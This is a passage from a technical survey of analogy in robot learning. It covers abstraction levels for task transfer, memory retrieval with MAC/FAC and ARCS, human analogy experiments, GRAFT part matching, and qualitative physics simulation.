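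Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2021), in *Abstraction in data-sparse task transfer*, arrange the four things that Fitzgerald's robot keeps from a demonstration as nested parts. For step $i$ of a task, the motion is

$$a_i\big(p_i(f_i(E))\big)$$

$E$ holds the position and size of every object the camera detects, and $f_i$ picks out the one that matters for this step, for instance the pasta bowl. Then $p_i$ uses the bowl's position to compute an end point for the hand, such as 5 cm above the bowl, and $a_i$ fits the stored movement to that point. Removing parts from the inside out makes the description more abstract, and each removed part has to be filled in again from the new scene.

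| Level | Kept from the demonstration | Filled in for the new scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Movement shape, hand offsets, choice of objects | Positions and sizes, by the camera |
| 2 | Movement shape, hand offsets | Also which new object replaces which old one, by a person |
| 3 | Movement shape | Also the hand offsets, by a person |

Fitzgerald and colleagues tried all three levels on two tasks, using one arm of a robot called Curi. The first task was to scoop pasta from one bowl into another, and moving any amount counted as a success if the receiving bowl stayed upright. The second was to place a plate between a cup and a block that stood for a utensil, without touching either. The robot worked from a single demonstration of each task, though for scooping the experimenters recorded three and kept the most reliable. They tested each level ten times on each of three kinds of change, for 90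 trials per task. The 2016 paper gives the scooping results, and a 2022 set of slides by Fitzgerald, *Abstraction in Data-Sparse Task Transfer for Interactive Robots*, adds those for the plate.

| Successes out of 10 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping, objects moved | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scooping, objects replaced | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Scooping, longer scoop | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Plate, objects moved | 10 | 9 | 10 |
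| Plate, objects replaced | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plate, cup and utensil rotated | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The less the new scene resembled the old one, the more abstract the description had to be. (In the 2021 article, Fitzgerald and colleagues credit levels 1 and 2 with handling replaced objects in the scooping task. This looks like a slip, since the counts show levels 2 and 3.)

The score of 0 out of 10 at level 1 follows from the definition, because the robot aims for a particular bowl and has nowhere to aim if that bowl is gone. The results for the longer scoop and the rotated table are more informative, because they show that the shape of one demonstrated movement was still useful when both the objects and the hand's position relative to them had changed. All three failures at level 3 in the rotated scenes happened because the front of the robot's hand hit the cup. The offset did not account for the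 size of the hand or the cup.

In these trials, a person typed in all the new correspondences and offsets. Level 3 is therefore the most general level partly because it leaves the most for a person to do, which Fitzgerald and colleagues describe as a trade-off between generality and the amount of new information needed. Their robot also could not tell which level a new scene required, and always choosing level 3 would mean asking for help even when somebody had only moved the bowl.

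These results may partly support the view of Chalmers and colleagues. The description that works depends on what it is compared with, so nobody can choose the best one when the robot stores the episode. Fitzgerald and colleagues handle this by storing every part of the description and leaving some out later. But the designers chose those parts, and leaving some out cannot add a fact the robot never stored.

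### Asking a person for a few of the pairs

Level 2 needs an object mapping, and similarity alone often cannot provide it because the right match for an object depends on the task. When the robot sets a table, the mug should correspond to a cup, but when it serves beans, the mug should correspond to the ladle.

In *Situated Mapping for Transfer Learning* (Fitzgerald, Bullard and colleagues, 2016), a teacher gives the robot the first few pairs of matching objects and the robot predicts the rest. It uses the pairs it was given to infer which features matter. If the teacher matches a red bowl with a blue bowl, for example, colour probably doesn't matter in the task and shape may. In physical tests, the robot needed help with only the first of 14 steps when sorting and the first 5 of 12 when assembling. Sorting probably needs less help because a single feature can decide where everything goes,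 whereas each part of an assembly may be placed for a different reason.

Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2017), in *Human-Robot Co-Creativity*, describe how the exchange could work on a real robot. After each step the robot asks, "What do I use next?", and the teacher hands it the object. The robot can also ask where to put the object, and the teacher points. After each answer the robot recalculates its confidence in the rest of the mapping.

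Fitzgerald and colleagues propose a similar approach for hand offsets, which require more from the teacher. If a new object is too unlike the one it replaces, the robot asks the teacher to move its hand into position for the next step, and records the offset from the nearest object. If the object differs even more, the robot first looks for another demonstration that involved it. For example, a robot that has learned to pour from a mug and, separately, to pick up a bowl might combine the two to pour from the bowl. If that fails, it asks the teacher to demonstrate the step. Fitzgerald and colleagues had not implemented either procedure on a physical robot when they published this, but they later had teachers correct a robot's movements with unfamiliar tools.

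Asking the teacher takes less effort than recording a new demonstration, and it corrects the description where it fails. It also relies on the teacher knowing the goal, because the robot doesn't. A robot that has been told the mug replaces the ladle still doesn't know that the goal was to get beans into a bowl.

### Language models as the source

A large language model trained on text about mugs, ladles and beans can describe the kitchen without a programmer or a teacher, and it can also propose the mapping. FUNCTO already uses a vision-language model to find the points on a mug that matter for pouring. This removes part of the 1992 objection, because nobody tailors the description to a particular analogy in advance, and the model can take one situation into account when describing the other. The model may still be repeating familiar comparisons, though, and could fail on an unfamiliar one.

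*Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with human participants on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings like Copycat's and grids of digits modelled on a standard intelligence test. GPT-3 matched or beat the participants in most settings, with no training on the tasks. It did badly on a more physical problem, similar to the one with the beans. Asked how to get gumballs from one bowl to another with some household objects, it produced elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense.

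Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat, and Martha Lewis suspected that the letter puzzles were too familiar. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave people and three GPT models the puzzles with altered alphabets. If b and n are swapped, for example, the letter after a is n, and "a n c" should change to "a n d". People still did well, but the models did much worse. In a follow-up that year, Lewis and Mitchell found that moving the blank in the digit grids also lowered the models' scores. On analogies between stories, the order of the answer choices affected the models' answers but not people's.

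Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabets test analogy and also the ability to track exact positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of that time were poor at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to work out the positions, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people.

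Both findings can be right. Altering the alphabet leaves the mapping the same but makes the description harder to build, because the solver must first work out which letter follows which. GPT-4 could apparently do the mapping once a program had supplied the letter order. This supports Webb and colleagues on the narrow question of whether the models could reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell's result matters more to anyone who wants a model to describe a new situation unaided, because the failure was in the description.

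The GPT models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their scores don't limit what current models can do. The testing method is still useful. A robot builder can rename the objects, reorder the options or change one physical fact, such as putting holes in the mug, and check whether the proposed mapping changes only when it should.

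## Finding a useful episode in memory

So far, someone has always supplied the remembered situation. SME received the water and coffee examples together, and a person gave Fitzgerald's robot the right demonstration. After a year in kitchens, a robot might have 100,000 episodes in memory, and when it sees the mug and the beans, it has to find the episode with the ladle.

Running a mapping program on every episode to find the best match is slow. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) report in *MAC/FAC* that the mapping program SME took about four seconds on average to compare two stories. At that speed, 100,000 comparisons take more than four days. A crude comparison that ignores structure took about two thousandths of a second, which cuts the search to just over three minutes. Computers are much faster today. However, the crude comparison only counts what two descriptions have in common, and much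 of that is usually what things look like.

### A cheap search, then a careful one

MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", uses both kinds of comparison. Each stored episode has a content vector, a list of how many times each predicate (each attribute, relation or function) occurs in its description. The vector records that CAUSE occurs twice, for example, but not what caused what. When a new situation arrives, the program computes its vector $p$ and compares it with the vector $e$ of every episode:

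$$\text{score} = \frac{p \cdot e}{|p|\,|e|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two counts for each predicate and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors stops long descriptions from scoring higher just because they are long. The program keeps the best episode and any others that score within 10% of it. SME then maps each of these episodes onto the new situation, and the program again keeps the best and any within 10% of it.

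Suppose the robot sees a white ceramic mug, a white ceramic bowl and a steel pot of beans, and somebody wants the beans in the bowl. It remembers moving a white mug from the dish rack to a cupboard with a white plate in it, ladling beans with a steel ladle from a steel pot into a steel bowl, and wiping a steel counter with a white cloth.

| Predicate | Now | Putting a mug away | Ladling beans | Wiping a counter |
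|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHITE | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CERAMIC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| STEEL | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| IN | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WANTED | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FITS-INTO | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CAN-HOLD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LIFT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CAUSE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WIPE, CLEAN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| **Score** | | **0.84** | **0.59** | **0.41** |

For the ladle, the dot product is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. The vectors have lengths 4 and 4.24, so the cosine similarity is 0.59. The episode with the cupboard scores 0.84, which puts the cut-off at about 0.76, and the ladle's score is below it.

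SME would have ranked the ladle episode higher, because all the relations in the present scene have counterparts there. The mapping pairs the ladle with the mug and suggests lifting the mug to get beans into the bowl. But SME receives only the cupboard episode. In that episode the mug was in one place and somebody wanted it in another, as with the beans now, so SME pairs the old mug with the beans, and the mapping suggests picking up the beans. If the mug and bowl on the counter had been steel, the ladle episode would have scored highest, at 0.94, although colour and material have nothing to do with scooping.

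### Tests against people and against ARCS

Forbus and colleagues wanted their program to make this kind of mistake because they were modelling human memory. They tested it on stories from an earlier experiment. In one, a hunter attacks a hawk and fails because he has no feathers for his crossbow. The hawk offers him some of hers, and he promises to leave her alone. In that experiment, people read 32 stories, and about a week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. They recalled the original 53% of the time when the new story had similar characters and events but a different causal structure, 12% when it had the same causal structure but different characters, and 3% when it shared only the kinds of event. They later rated the stories with similar characters and events, which they had recalled most easily, as poor guides to what would happen in the other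 story.

The program reproduced this order. With 18 stories in memory, it found the original for every new story that matched in both characters and structure, for 89% of the look-alikes and for 67% of the analogies. These rates are much higher than people's, especially for analogies, but Forbus and colleagues counted a matching order as success and did not try to match the rates. They point out that the program had fewer stories to search and no week-long delay during which it could forget them.

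Further tests varied the two cut-offs and the content of the vectors to see which parts of the model mattered. Vectors with only attributes never reproduced the human order, and vectors with only relations did so only when the first stage passed on about half of memory, which defeats the purpose of having a first stage.

The main rival was ARCS, which Paul Thagard, Keith Holyoak and colleagues published in 1990. It extends the approach to mapping that they used in ACME. ARCS builds a network of possible pairings for every stored item that has a predicate similar to one in the new situation. The items then compete until the network settles. ARCS uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, to decide which predicates are similar.

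Forbus and colleagues tested MAC/FAC and ARCS on the ARCS team's descriptions of 100 of Aesop's fables and 25 Shakespeare plays. With only the fables in memory, both programs retrieved "Sour Grapes" when given variations on it. After the researchers added the plays, ARCS retrieved *The Taming of the Shrew* for an analogue of "Sour Grapes", while MAC/FAC still retrieved the fable. Given *West Side Story*, ARCS took over an hour and ranked *A Midsummer Night's Dream* just above *Romeo and Juliet*. MAC/FAC returned only *Romeo and Juliet*, in eight seconds.

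Much of the difference came from WordNet. When Forbus and colleagues restricted ARCS to identical predicates, it recovered "Sour Grapes" and put *Romeo and Juliet* first, though it still did badly on the hawk stories. MAC/FAC also erred on the hawk stories, retrieving the original even for the story that shared only kinds of event, which people rarely do. Forbus and colleagues attribute this to the sparse descriptions. They also concede that ARCS can model competition between memories, which MAC/FAC leaves out and which seems to help structurally similar memories. In AMBR, a later model, the program's current focus of attention can also change what it recalls.

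### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known evidence that people fail to retrieve useful analogies comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), in which Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

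Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but small groups can pass. He sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive at the same time. In a variant, the general divides his army the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see.

| What students had read | Hint that a story might help | Found the converging rays |
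|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, still in front of them | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story, still in front of them | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story, memorized with two others | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story, memorized with two others | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story, memorized alone | No | 41% of 17 |
| Fortress story, memorized after a first try at the problem | No | 35% of 20 |

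The figures include some incomplete solutions. The two groups that memorized three stories are the most useful comparison, though they were small. Both could recall about three quarters of the fortress story, and the hint did not say which story to use. The students without the hint therefore remembered the story and could presumably have mapped it to the problem. Twelve of these 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, and perhaps only one actually used them. In the last two rows, a later hint raised the total to about three quarters.

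The parade result concerns mapping rather than retrieval, since the students could look back at the story. Its solution is worded almost identically, but the problem it solves is less like the doctor's.

Trying harder doesn't seem to help people retrieve analogies. Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants were told to write down as many proverbs as possible, but only ones with a similar underlying meaning. They listed far fewer superficially similar proverbs than people without this instruction, but no more analogies. This fits a two-stage model in which people can reject a bad match once it comes to mind but cannot control what comes to mind.

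### Comparing two examples

Comparing two examples does help people transfer what they learned. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), a follow-up to their first study, Gick and Holyoak proposed that people who work out a general schema from concrete stories will transfer it more easily. A schema here is a description of what the stories have in common, such as "send weak forces from many sides at once". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found more transfer when people had to compare two stories than when they only read both.

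Comparing two examples can also help people recall much older memories. *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of 124 management consultants on a training course. All read two cases about contracts whose terms depend on a future event, as in a bet, but 64 compared the cases while 60 studied them one at a time. Asked for an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience, 35 of those who had compared the cases gave a full example, against 21 of the others. In a practice negotiation afterwards, 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases used such a contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Since the remembered deals were often years old, comparison must have changed what the consultants searched their memory with, not how they had stored the deals.

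Gentner and colleagues then gave the tumour problem to 227 students who had read the fortress story as one of five cases. Of those who compared it with a similar problem about a fire, 31% found the converging-rays solution, against 5% of those who took the problems separately. This is weaker evidence about retrieval than the gap in solutions suggests, because only 18% of the students who compared the problems and 14% of the others said that an earlier story had come to mind. Those who compared the problems were also told that one strategy would solve both, so some may have worked out the answer from the two problems without the fortress story.

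Gentner and colleagues tested MAC/FAC's explanation with 76 stories in memory. When the program searched with a single story, it retrieved a look-alike in at least 86% of cases and an analogy in at most 14%. They then had SME compare two analogous stories and keep only their common structure, or schema. When the program searched with this schema, it retrieved the analogy 86% of the time. About 80% of the predicates in a schema were relations, compared with about 40% in a story.

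In the kitchen example too, if we delete WHITE, CERAMIC and STEEL from all the vectors, the ladle scores 0.88 and the cupboard 0.71, so only the ladle remains a candidate. A robot could get a similar effect by comparing several scooping episodes and storing what they share, but it would still need a varied vocabulary of relations. If all its episodes consist of IN, LIFT and CAUSE, their vectors will hardly differ once the attributes are removed. Forbus and colleagues had this problem when they used relations alone. Experts may have a similar advantage. In Laura Novick's studies, also from the 1980s, expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall a problem with the same structure, and quicker to reject one that only looked similar.

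### Robots that search by image

*A Visual Analogy Approach to Source Case Retrieval in Robot Learning* (Fitzgerald, McGreggor and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways of finding a similar demonstration from pictures. Nine people closed boxes and poured from containers while an overhead camera recorded the table before and after. The simplest method counted the small distinctive patches that two demonstrations had in common. The second compared how such patches had moved between the before and after pictures. The third, fractal analogy, described how pieces of the before picture could be turned, flipped and recoloured to make the after picture. The last two methods are closer to relational similarity, because they compare what changed rather than what was on the table.

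| Share of searches that found the right skill | Counting patches | Movement of patches | Fractal analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects, 48 stored demonstrations | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Same objects, 5 stored demonstrations | 100% | 35.2% | 87% |
| Different objects, about 15 stored demonstrations | 93.8% | 84.5% | 65.3% |

The surface method performed best, even with different objects. But memory held only two skills, so there were few misleading look-alikes, and picking at random from the last set would have been right about 40% of the time. Patch counting once matched the demonstrator's hand to a pouring container. Fractal analogy once mistook a moving box lid for moving coffee beans, since in both cases something had moved from one part of the picture to another.

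All three methods compare a new demonstration with old ones, so they also need a picture of the finished task, which a robot looking at a mug and a pot of beans does not have.

More recent systems compare learned image features. A network turns the current picture into a list of numbers, and the system finds the stored picture with the most similar list. CLIP learned its features by matching images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. These lists work much like content vectors, except that people can't tell what each number stands for. DINOBot and MT3 use learned features to choose a demonstration before replaying its motion, and some policies repeat the search as they act. ROBO-ABC uses these features to find a similar object that someone has already handled, then looks for the matching place to grasp on the new one.

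### Matching the handle, not the whole object

Suppose a robot has learned to hold a watering can by its handle and now sees a mug for the first time. The handles are alike, but the can is much larger, has a long spout and is used in the garden, so comparing the whole objects makes them seem less similar. Many systems also search by category or description first, so they may discard the can before comparing any shapes. Lin, Mishra and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAFT* that this limits retrieval to near-copies of the new object, and they compare parts instead.

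GRAFT describes each object as a graph. The nodes are its parts, such as handle, body and spout, with their size, shape and learned image features. The edges record how far apart the parts are and at what angle. For each remembered object, GRAFT looks for a plan $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ says how much of the weight of remembered part $i$ goes to new part $j$. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,i',j,j'} |A_{ii'} - B_{jj'}|\,T_{ij}T_{i'j'} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}T_{ij} \;+\; \text{penalties}$$

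$A_{ii'}$ is the spacing between two parts of the remembered object, and $B_{jj'}$ is the spacing between two parts of the new one. The first sum is therefore small when parts that are close together on the can are matched to parts that are close together on the mug. $M_{ij}$ measures how different two parts are in size and appearance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sums. The penalties discourage leaving weight unassigned but do not forbid it, so the can's spout can be left unmatched. SME's one-to-one rule also allows unmatched parts, but GRAFT can split one part's weight among several parts.

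The weights focus the comparison on the part that matters for grasping. A remembered part's weight is its volume times $0.6^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps from the part the person touched. For the can, the factor is 1 for the handle, 0.6 for the body and 0.36 for the spout. The part that matters on the mug is unknown, so GRAFT starts with the parts' volumes as weights. It computes a plan, shifts the weights towards the parts that received the most weight in that plan, and repeats. GRAFT retrieves the remembered objects with the lowest final cost, then transfers the grasp point to the matching part.

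GRAFT's structural comparison takes about 2 milliseconds per pair of objects, as long as MAC/FAC's crude comparison took in 1994. GRAFT can therefore compare structure with every stored object without a crude first stage, at least for a library of a few thousand. The comparison is fast partly because an object has only a handful of parts, whereas the hawk stories and similar descriptions averaged 67 statements.

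Lin and colleagues tested it in simulation with one demonstration each for a bucket, a teapot, a wine bottle and a mug. The new objects were a kettle, a handbag, a briefcase, a phone, a remote control and three kinds of bottle or spray. A free-floating gripper tried to pick up each new object 12 times.

| Method | What it uses | Successful lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Act | A network trained to predict where to act | 36.5% |
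| ROBO-ABC with CLIP | Similar whole object | 42.7% |
| ROBO-ABC with DINO | Similar whole object | 43.8% |
| AnyGrasp | A grasp planner with no remembered object | 59.4% |
| GRAFT | Similar parts, then AnyGrasp | 81.3% |

In a separate test of where to grasp, 85% of GRAFT's points fell in a suitable region, against 69% for the better version of ROBO-ABC. GRAFT's figure fell to 38% when Lin and colleagues removed the graph structure but stayed at 85% when they removed the DINO features, so its accuracy depended mostly on the arrangement of the parts and very little on their appearance.

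GRAFT also adapted recorded demonstrations to new objects to create training data for other robots. In 500 attempts, 63% of the adapted motions succeeded, compared with 11% for a standard method that ignored differences in shape.

GRAFT requires an object's parts to be identified. For its trials on a real arm, a person marked them on a 3D scan, though Lin and colleagues also report results with automatic segmentation. The tests cover only picking up and placing, and the method may fail on soft objects because their parts do not keep the same arrangement. In the beans example, GRAFT could show the robot how to hold the mug, but it could not retrieve the ladle as an example of scooping, because it stores only where people held things and not what they used them for.

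### When nothing in memory fits

A robot may have no useful episode in memory. People can say that nothing comes to mind, but most of these programs return their best match, however bad it is.

MAC/FAC sets its cut-offs relative to the best score, so the best candidate passes the first stage even if it is a poor match. The program returns nothing only if SME finds no consistent match with any candidate that passed, which is rare. ARCS had no fixed rule for what counts as retrieved, and its designers sometimes counted stories with negative activation. Fitzgerald's patch-counting method returns nothing only if the new pictures share no patches with any stored ones. GRAFT always returns a fixed number of objects, and any search for the nearest list of image features will find one, however poor the match.

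Forbus and colleagues suggest adding a minimum score. In the kitchen example, a minimum at the first stage would not help, because the useless cupboard episode scored 0.84 and the useful ladle episode 0.59. A minimum at the second stage makes more sense. *Romeo and Juliet* was retrieved for both *Hamlet* and *West Side Story*, but SME scored the match with *West Side Story* at 16.51 and the one with *Hamlet* at 6.79. Since SME adds up the scores of the matched statements, the minimum would have to account for the size of the descriptions.

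Without such a check, a robot can do worse with a memory than without one. In the simulated lifts, AnyGrasp succeeded more often on its own than ROBO-ABC did with a remembered object. Errors in transferring the grasp point may explain part of that gap, but in a quarter of ROBO-ABC's trials the planner found no valid grasp near the point transferred from memory.

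## Predicting what happens next from a remembered behaviour

Suppose the robot has retrieved the episode with the ladle and mapped it onto the mug. Before moving, it needs some idea of what will happen to the beans. The episode gives part of the answer, because it records what happened after the ladle went in. The robot could also predict the outcome from general knowledge of how things behave. Researchers in qualitative physics, a branch of artificial intelligence that flourished in the 1980s, tried this first, and later programs that predict from memory borrowed their way of describing change.

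A qualitative description of a sink with the tap running places the water level relative to a few important values, called landmarks, such as empty and the rim, rather than giving it in centimetres. It also records whether the level is rising, steady or falling, and it may compare two quantities, as in "the coffee is hotter than the ice". A state is one combination of these positions, directions and comparisons. A new state begins when a quantity reaches a landmark, changes direction or becomes equal to another.

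In qualitative process theory, which Kenneth Forbus published in 1984, every change comes from a process. *A Unified Approach to Explanation and Theory Formation* (Falkenhainer, 1990) defines liquid flow as a process that requires a liquid, a source, a destination and an open path between them, with higher pressure at the source. While the process runs, the flow rate equals the difference in pressure, and the amount of liquid falls at the source and rises at the destination. The flow stops once the pressures are equal, and a program can predict this final state without any numerical values.

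### Too many futures, some of them impossible

The most widely used program of this kind is QSIM, which Benjamin Kuipers introduced in 1986. An example in de Jong's *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (2004) is a tank with water running in at a steady rate and out through a hole, much like a sink with the tap on and the plug out:

$$\dot a = i - f(a, r)$$

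Here $a$ is the amount of water, $i$ the inflow and $r$ the size of the hole. QSIM represents the outflow $f$ only as a quantity that grows with both $a$ and $r$. The outflow grows as the tank fills, but the description doesn't determine when it will equal the inflow. QSIM therefore predicts that the water may overflow, settle below the rim, or settle exactly at the rim, and each outcome is correct for some tank that fits the description.

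The number of possible next states grows with the number of quantities. In the worst case, this growth is exponential, and QSIM may never finish.

Some of the branches are also physically impossible. De Jong describes a weight moving back and forth on a spring without friction. After one full swing, QSIM allows the next swing to be larger, smaller or the same size. Only a swing of the same size is possible, because the total energy stays constant. Each step in the other two predictions is valid, so a program that checks one step at a time does not detect the error. To rule out these predictions, somebody has to add the energy equation to the model.

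Other errors disappear only if the program looks at how rates of change are themselves changing. Suppose the tank drains into a second one and both start empty. The net flow into the lower tank, $n_l$, grows at first and then reaches a maximum. QSIM allows it to fall afterwards, stay level, or start growing again. If each tank's outflow is proportional to the water in it, with constants $k_u$ and $k_l$, we can differentiate twice:

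$$\ddot n_l = k_u\,\dot n_u - k_l\,\dot n_l$$

At the maximum, $\dot n_l$ is zero. The net flow into the upper tank, $n_u$, is still shrinking, so $\dot n_u$ is negative. This makes the right-hand side negative, so $n_l$ must fall.

QSIM guarantees that its list contains every behaviour that is really possible, which matters to an engineer looking for faults. But Sacks and Doyle argued in the early 1990s that qualitative physics had failed to automate expert reasoning as it had promised. Forbus (1991) replied in *The Physics of Futures Past* that their picture of the field was inaccurate. According to de Jong, interest declined after the early 1990s, partly because of the impossible behaviours and the growing number of branches.

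### Simulation or memory

People seem to predict everyday events quickly, without listing dozens of outcomes. Psychologists say that people "run" a mental model. In *Qualitative mental models*, Forbus and Gentner (1997) compare three explanations of what this could mean, using the example of predicting what will happen as somebody fills a cup with coffee.

Forbus and Gentner accept that people use mental imagery to reason about space, but they doubt that people predict events by running a detailed mental simulation. If a half-full cup falls off a table, we can describe the stain on the rug afterwards, but we can't say beforehand what shape it will be.

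Another possibility is that people reason from general principles, as QSIM does. This would explain why we can manage without exact numbers and imagine several outcomes. However, Forbus and Gentner have never heard anyone mention the changing rates of change that such a program needs to rule out false steps. They call this an informal observation and know of no experiments on the question. They also think much of what people know is tied to particular things, such as coffee cups, rather than to containers in general.

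The remaining explanation is that people remember what happened last time. No two situations are the same, but Forbus and Gentner argue that one qualitative memory covers many situations, because two cups that differ only in size or in the speed of pouring go through the same states. Analogy extends the memory to still more situations, and several memories can contribute to one prediction. But memory alone can't explain how people sometimes apply general principles.

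Forbus and Gentner therefore propose a hybrid. A person first recalls similar behaviours and bases initial predictions on what happened in them. The person may then add or remove predictions using any general rules they know, such as that an overflowing cup would have coffee running down its outside. If several predictions are left, the person judges which is most likely, perhaps by how easily examples come to mind. A person who has never seen a ceramic cup shatter while being filled won't expect it to happen now. When the situation is very familiar and the memories agree, the process can stop after the first step.

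Forbus and Gentner place knowledge on a scale from specific memories to general theories. The most specific kind is a memory of your favourite cup overflowing onto your desk. A richer memory also records that you kept pouring after the cup was full, which caused the spill. Comparing several such memories may yield a rule that coffee cups overflow if you keep filling them, which they call a situated rule because it is general but still about coffee cups. The most general kind is a theory of containers and liquids like QSIM's. They expect beginners and experts to rely on memory more than people in between, since beginners have little else and experts have seen nearly everything.

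### Projecting the next state

Yan and Forbus built a program to test how well memory alone can predict what happens next. This is the same program that had to split a thermostat into two aspects. It stores behaviours as qualitative states and records which state followed which.

In one example, somebody puts a hot brick into cold water. The program searches its memory with MAC/FAC and finds one close match, in which hot coffee warms an ice cube through a silver bar. SME pairs the coffee with the brick, the ice cube with the water, and the bar with the surface where the brick touches the water.

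| | Remembered: coffee and ice cube | New: brick and water |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Coffee hotter and cooling, ice cube warming, heat flowing | Brick hotter and cooling, water warming, heat flowing |
| Next state | Equal temperatures, both steady, no flow | Equal temperatures, both steady, no flow (predicted) |

The memory records that the coffee's present state led to another state. The brick's situation has no matching fact, so SME produces a candidate inference that the brick's state will lead to "something like" the coffee's next state. The program creates a new state for the brick, looks up every fact about the coffee's next state, and translates those facts using the mapping. For example, "the coffee and the ice cube have the same temperature" becomes "the brick and the water have the same temperature".

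If a translated fact mentions something that has no counterpart yet, the program collects the conditions that the missing thing must meet and searches the new situation for something that meets them. If it finds nothing, it assumes that a new object exists. Finally, it checks that each predicted statement applies to the right kinds of things and that it can't prove the statement false. If a statement fails, the program tries another counterpart, and if that doesn't help, it goes back to the next best memory.

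The prediction about the brick is correct, but the program did not learn it from experience. Yan and Forbus generated the coffee example with a simulator that reasons from first principles and stored its output as memories. The example is also simplified, with an ice cube that warms but never melts. This does not matter for a moderately hot brick, but a red-hot brick would boil the water, and the coffee example does not include boiling.

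A second example applies the remembered behaviour of the heated room from the thermostat example to a new situation, a water tank. The room always loses some heat to the outside, and its furnace comes on below the set temperature and goes off above it. This gives a cycle of six states, in which the temperature is below, at and above the set point while rising, and then above, at and below it while falling. The tank has a ball floating in it. When the ball drops, it opens a valve that lets in water from a larger supply.

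| Heated room | Water tank |
|---|---|
| Air in the room | Water in the tank |
| Temperature | Water level |
| Set temperature | Proper water level |
| Furnace | Water supply |
| Sensor | Floating ball |
| Furnace on | Valve open |

Given a tank with a low float ball and an open valve, the program retrieves the cold room with its furnace on and predicts the five states that follow. The room and the tank share few visible features, so this is a transfer to a new physical domain, the hardest kind of change for a robot. But the program worked from a hand-written description whose structure already fitted the tank. Its prediction that the water will swing above and below the proper level may also be wrong, because a real float usually closes its valve gradually as the water rises, which would let the level settle.

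Yan and Forbus describe an error of this kind in another example. Some heating systems use a proportional controller, which turns the furnace down as the room approaches the set temperature. Yan and Forbus gave the program a room with such a controller that was slightly too cold and warming up. The program retrieved the ordinary on-off system and predicted that the furnace would run at full power. Neither check caught the error, because a furnace at full power is plausible in a heated room and the program had no rule to exclude it.

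Yan and Forbus suggest two remedies. A program with enough general knowledge could test the prediction against it, as in the hybrid. The program could also store each behaviour it failed to predict, so that it has a better example next time. Storing behaviours takes little effort, but the program would still have to retrieve the proportional system from among several similar-looking on-off ones, and it would learn of the failure only after the furnace had behaved differently from the prediction.

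Yan and Forbus ran four examples but reported no success rate, and they did not compare the program with a first-principles simulator or with people. The program avoids producing a large number of branches because it predicts only what happened in one remembered case, but it lacks QSIM's guarantee. If the water in the only remembered sink settled below the rim, the program will not predict an overflow. Using several memories at once would help, and Yan and Forbus mention this as a way to get several predictions.

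People also rely too heavily on familiar behaviour when they make predictions. In *Dark Knowledge in Qualitative Reasoning*, Forbus and Gentner discuss experiments by Cronin and colleagues in which people saw a graph of the flow into a system and had to sketch the amount that built up inside it. Many, including some with technical training, drew a curve shaped like the inflow, as if the total in a bathtub would fall whenever somebody turned down the tap. Forbus and Gentner suspect this habit comes from everyday experience, where turning a tap further usually gives more water straight away, though this is true only of the flow from the tap and not of the amount in the tub.

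They also note that preparing input for such programs by hand does not scale, which is a serious problem for a robot with a year of kitchen memories. A person or program must divide continuous experience into states. In *Towards Qualitative Spatiotemporal Representations for Episodic Memory*, Hancock, Forbus and Hinrichs propose a rule for the strategy game Freeciv: a new episode starts whenever a player gains or loses a city, so 15 turns might become four episodes. A robot could similarly start a new episode whenever its gripper touches or releases something. Hancock and colleagues had no results when they published the plan.

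### A robot dog and a hidden bone

The programs described so far predict but do not act. *Building Robots with Analogy-Based Anticipation*, by Petkov, Naydenov and colleagues, connected prediction to movement in 2006. In its simulation, Sony's robot dog AIBO was in a room with a few coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. A bone was hidden behind one of them, and the dog had to decide where to look based on where it had found bones before.

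The robot used AMBR, a model of analogy in which the current focus of attention can change what the program recalls. In AMBR, every object, property and relation in memory is a unit with a level of activation. Activation spreads from what the robot perceives and from its goal. More active units work faster, and units below a threshold do nothing. Retrieval and mapping overlap, so pairings between old and new items compete while the program is still recalling more of the old episode.

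In one run, the dog faced three red cubes and the researchers directed its attention to the cubes' colours. In one of its four remembered episodes, the bone was behind the middle of three green objects. The program first paired "same colour" in the present scene with "same colour" in that episode. This led it to recall the rest of the episode, including the bone, and it eventually paired the middle cube with the middle green object.

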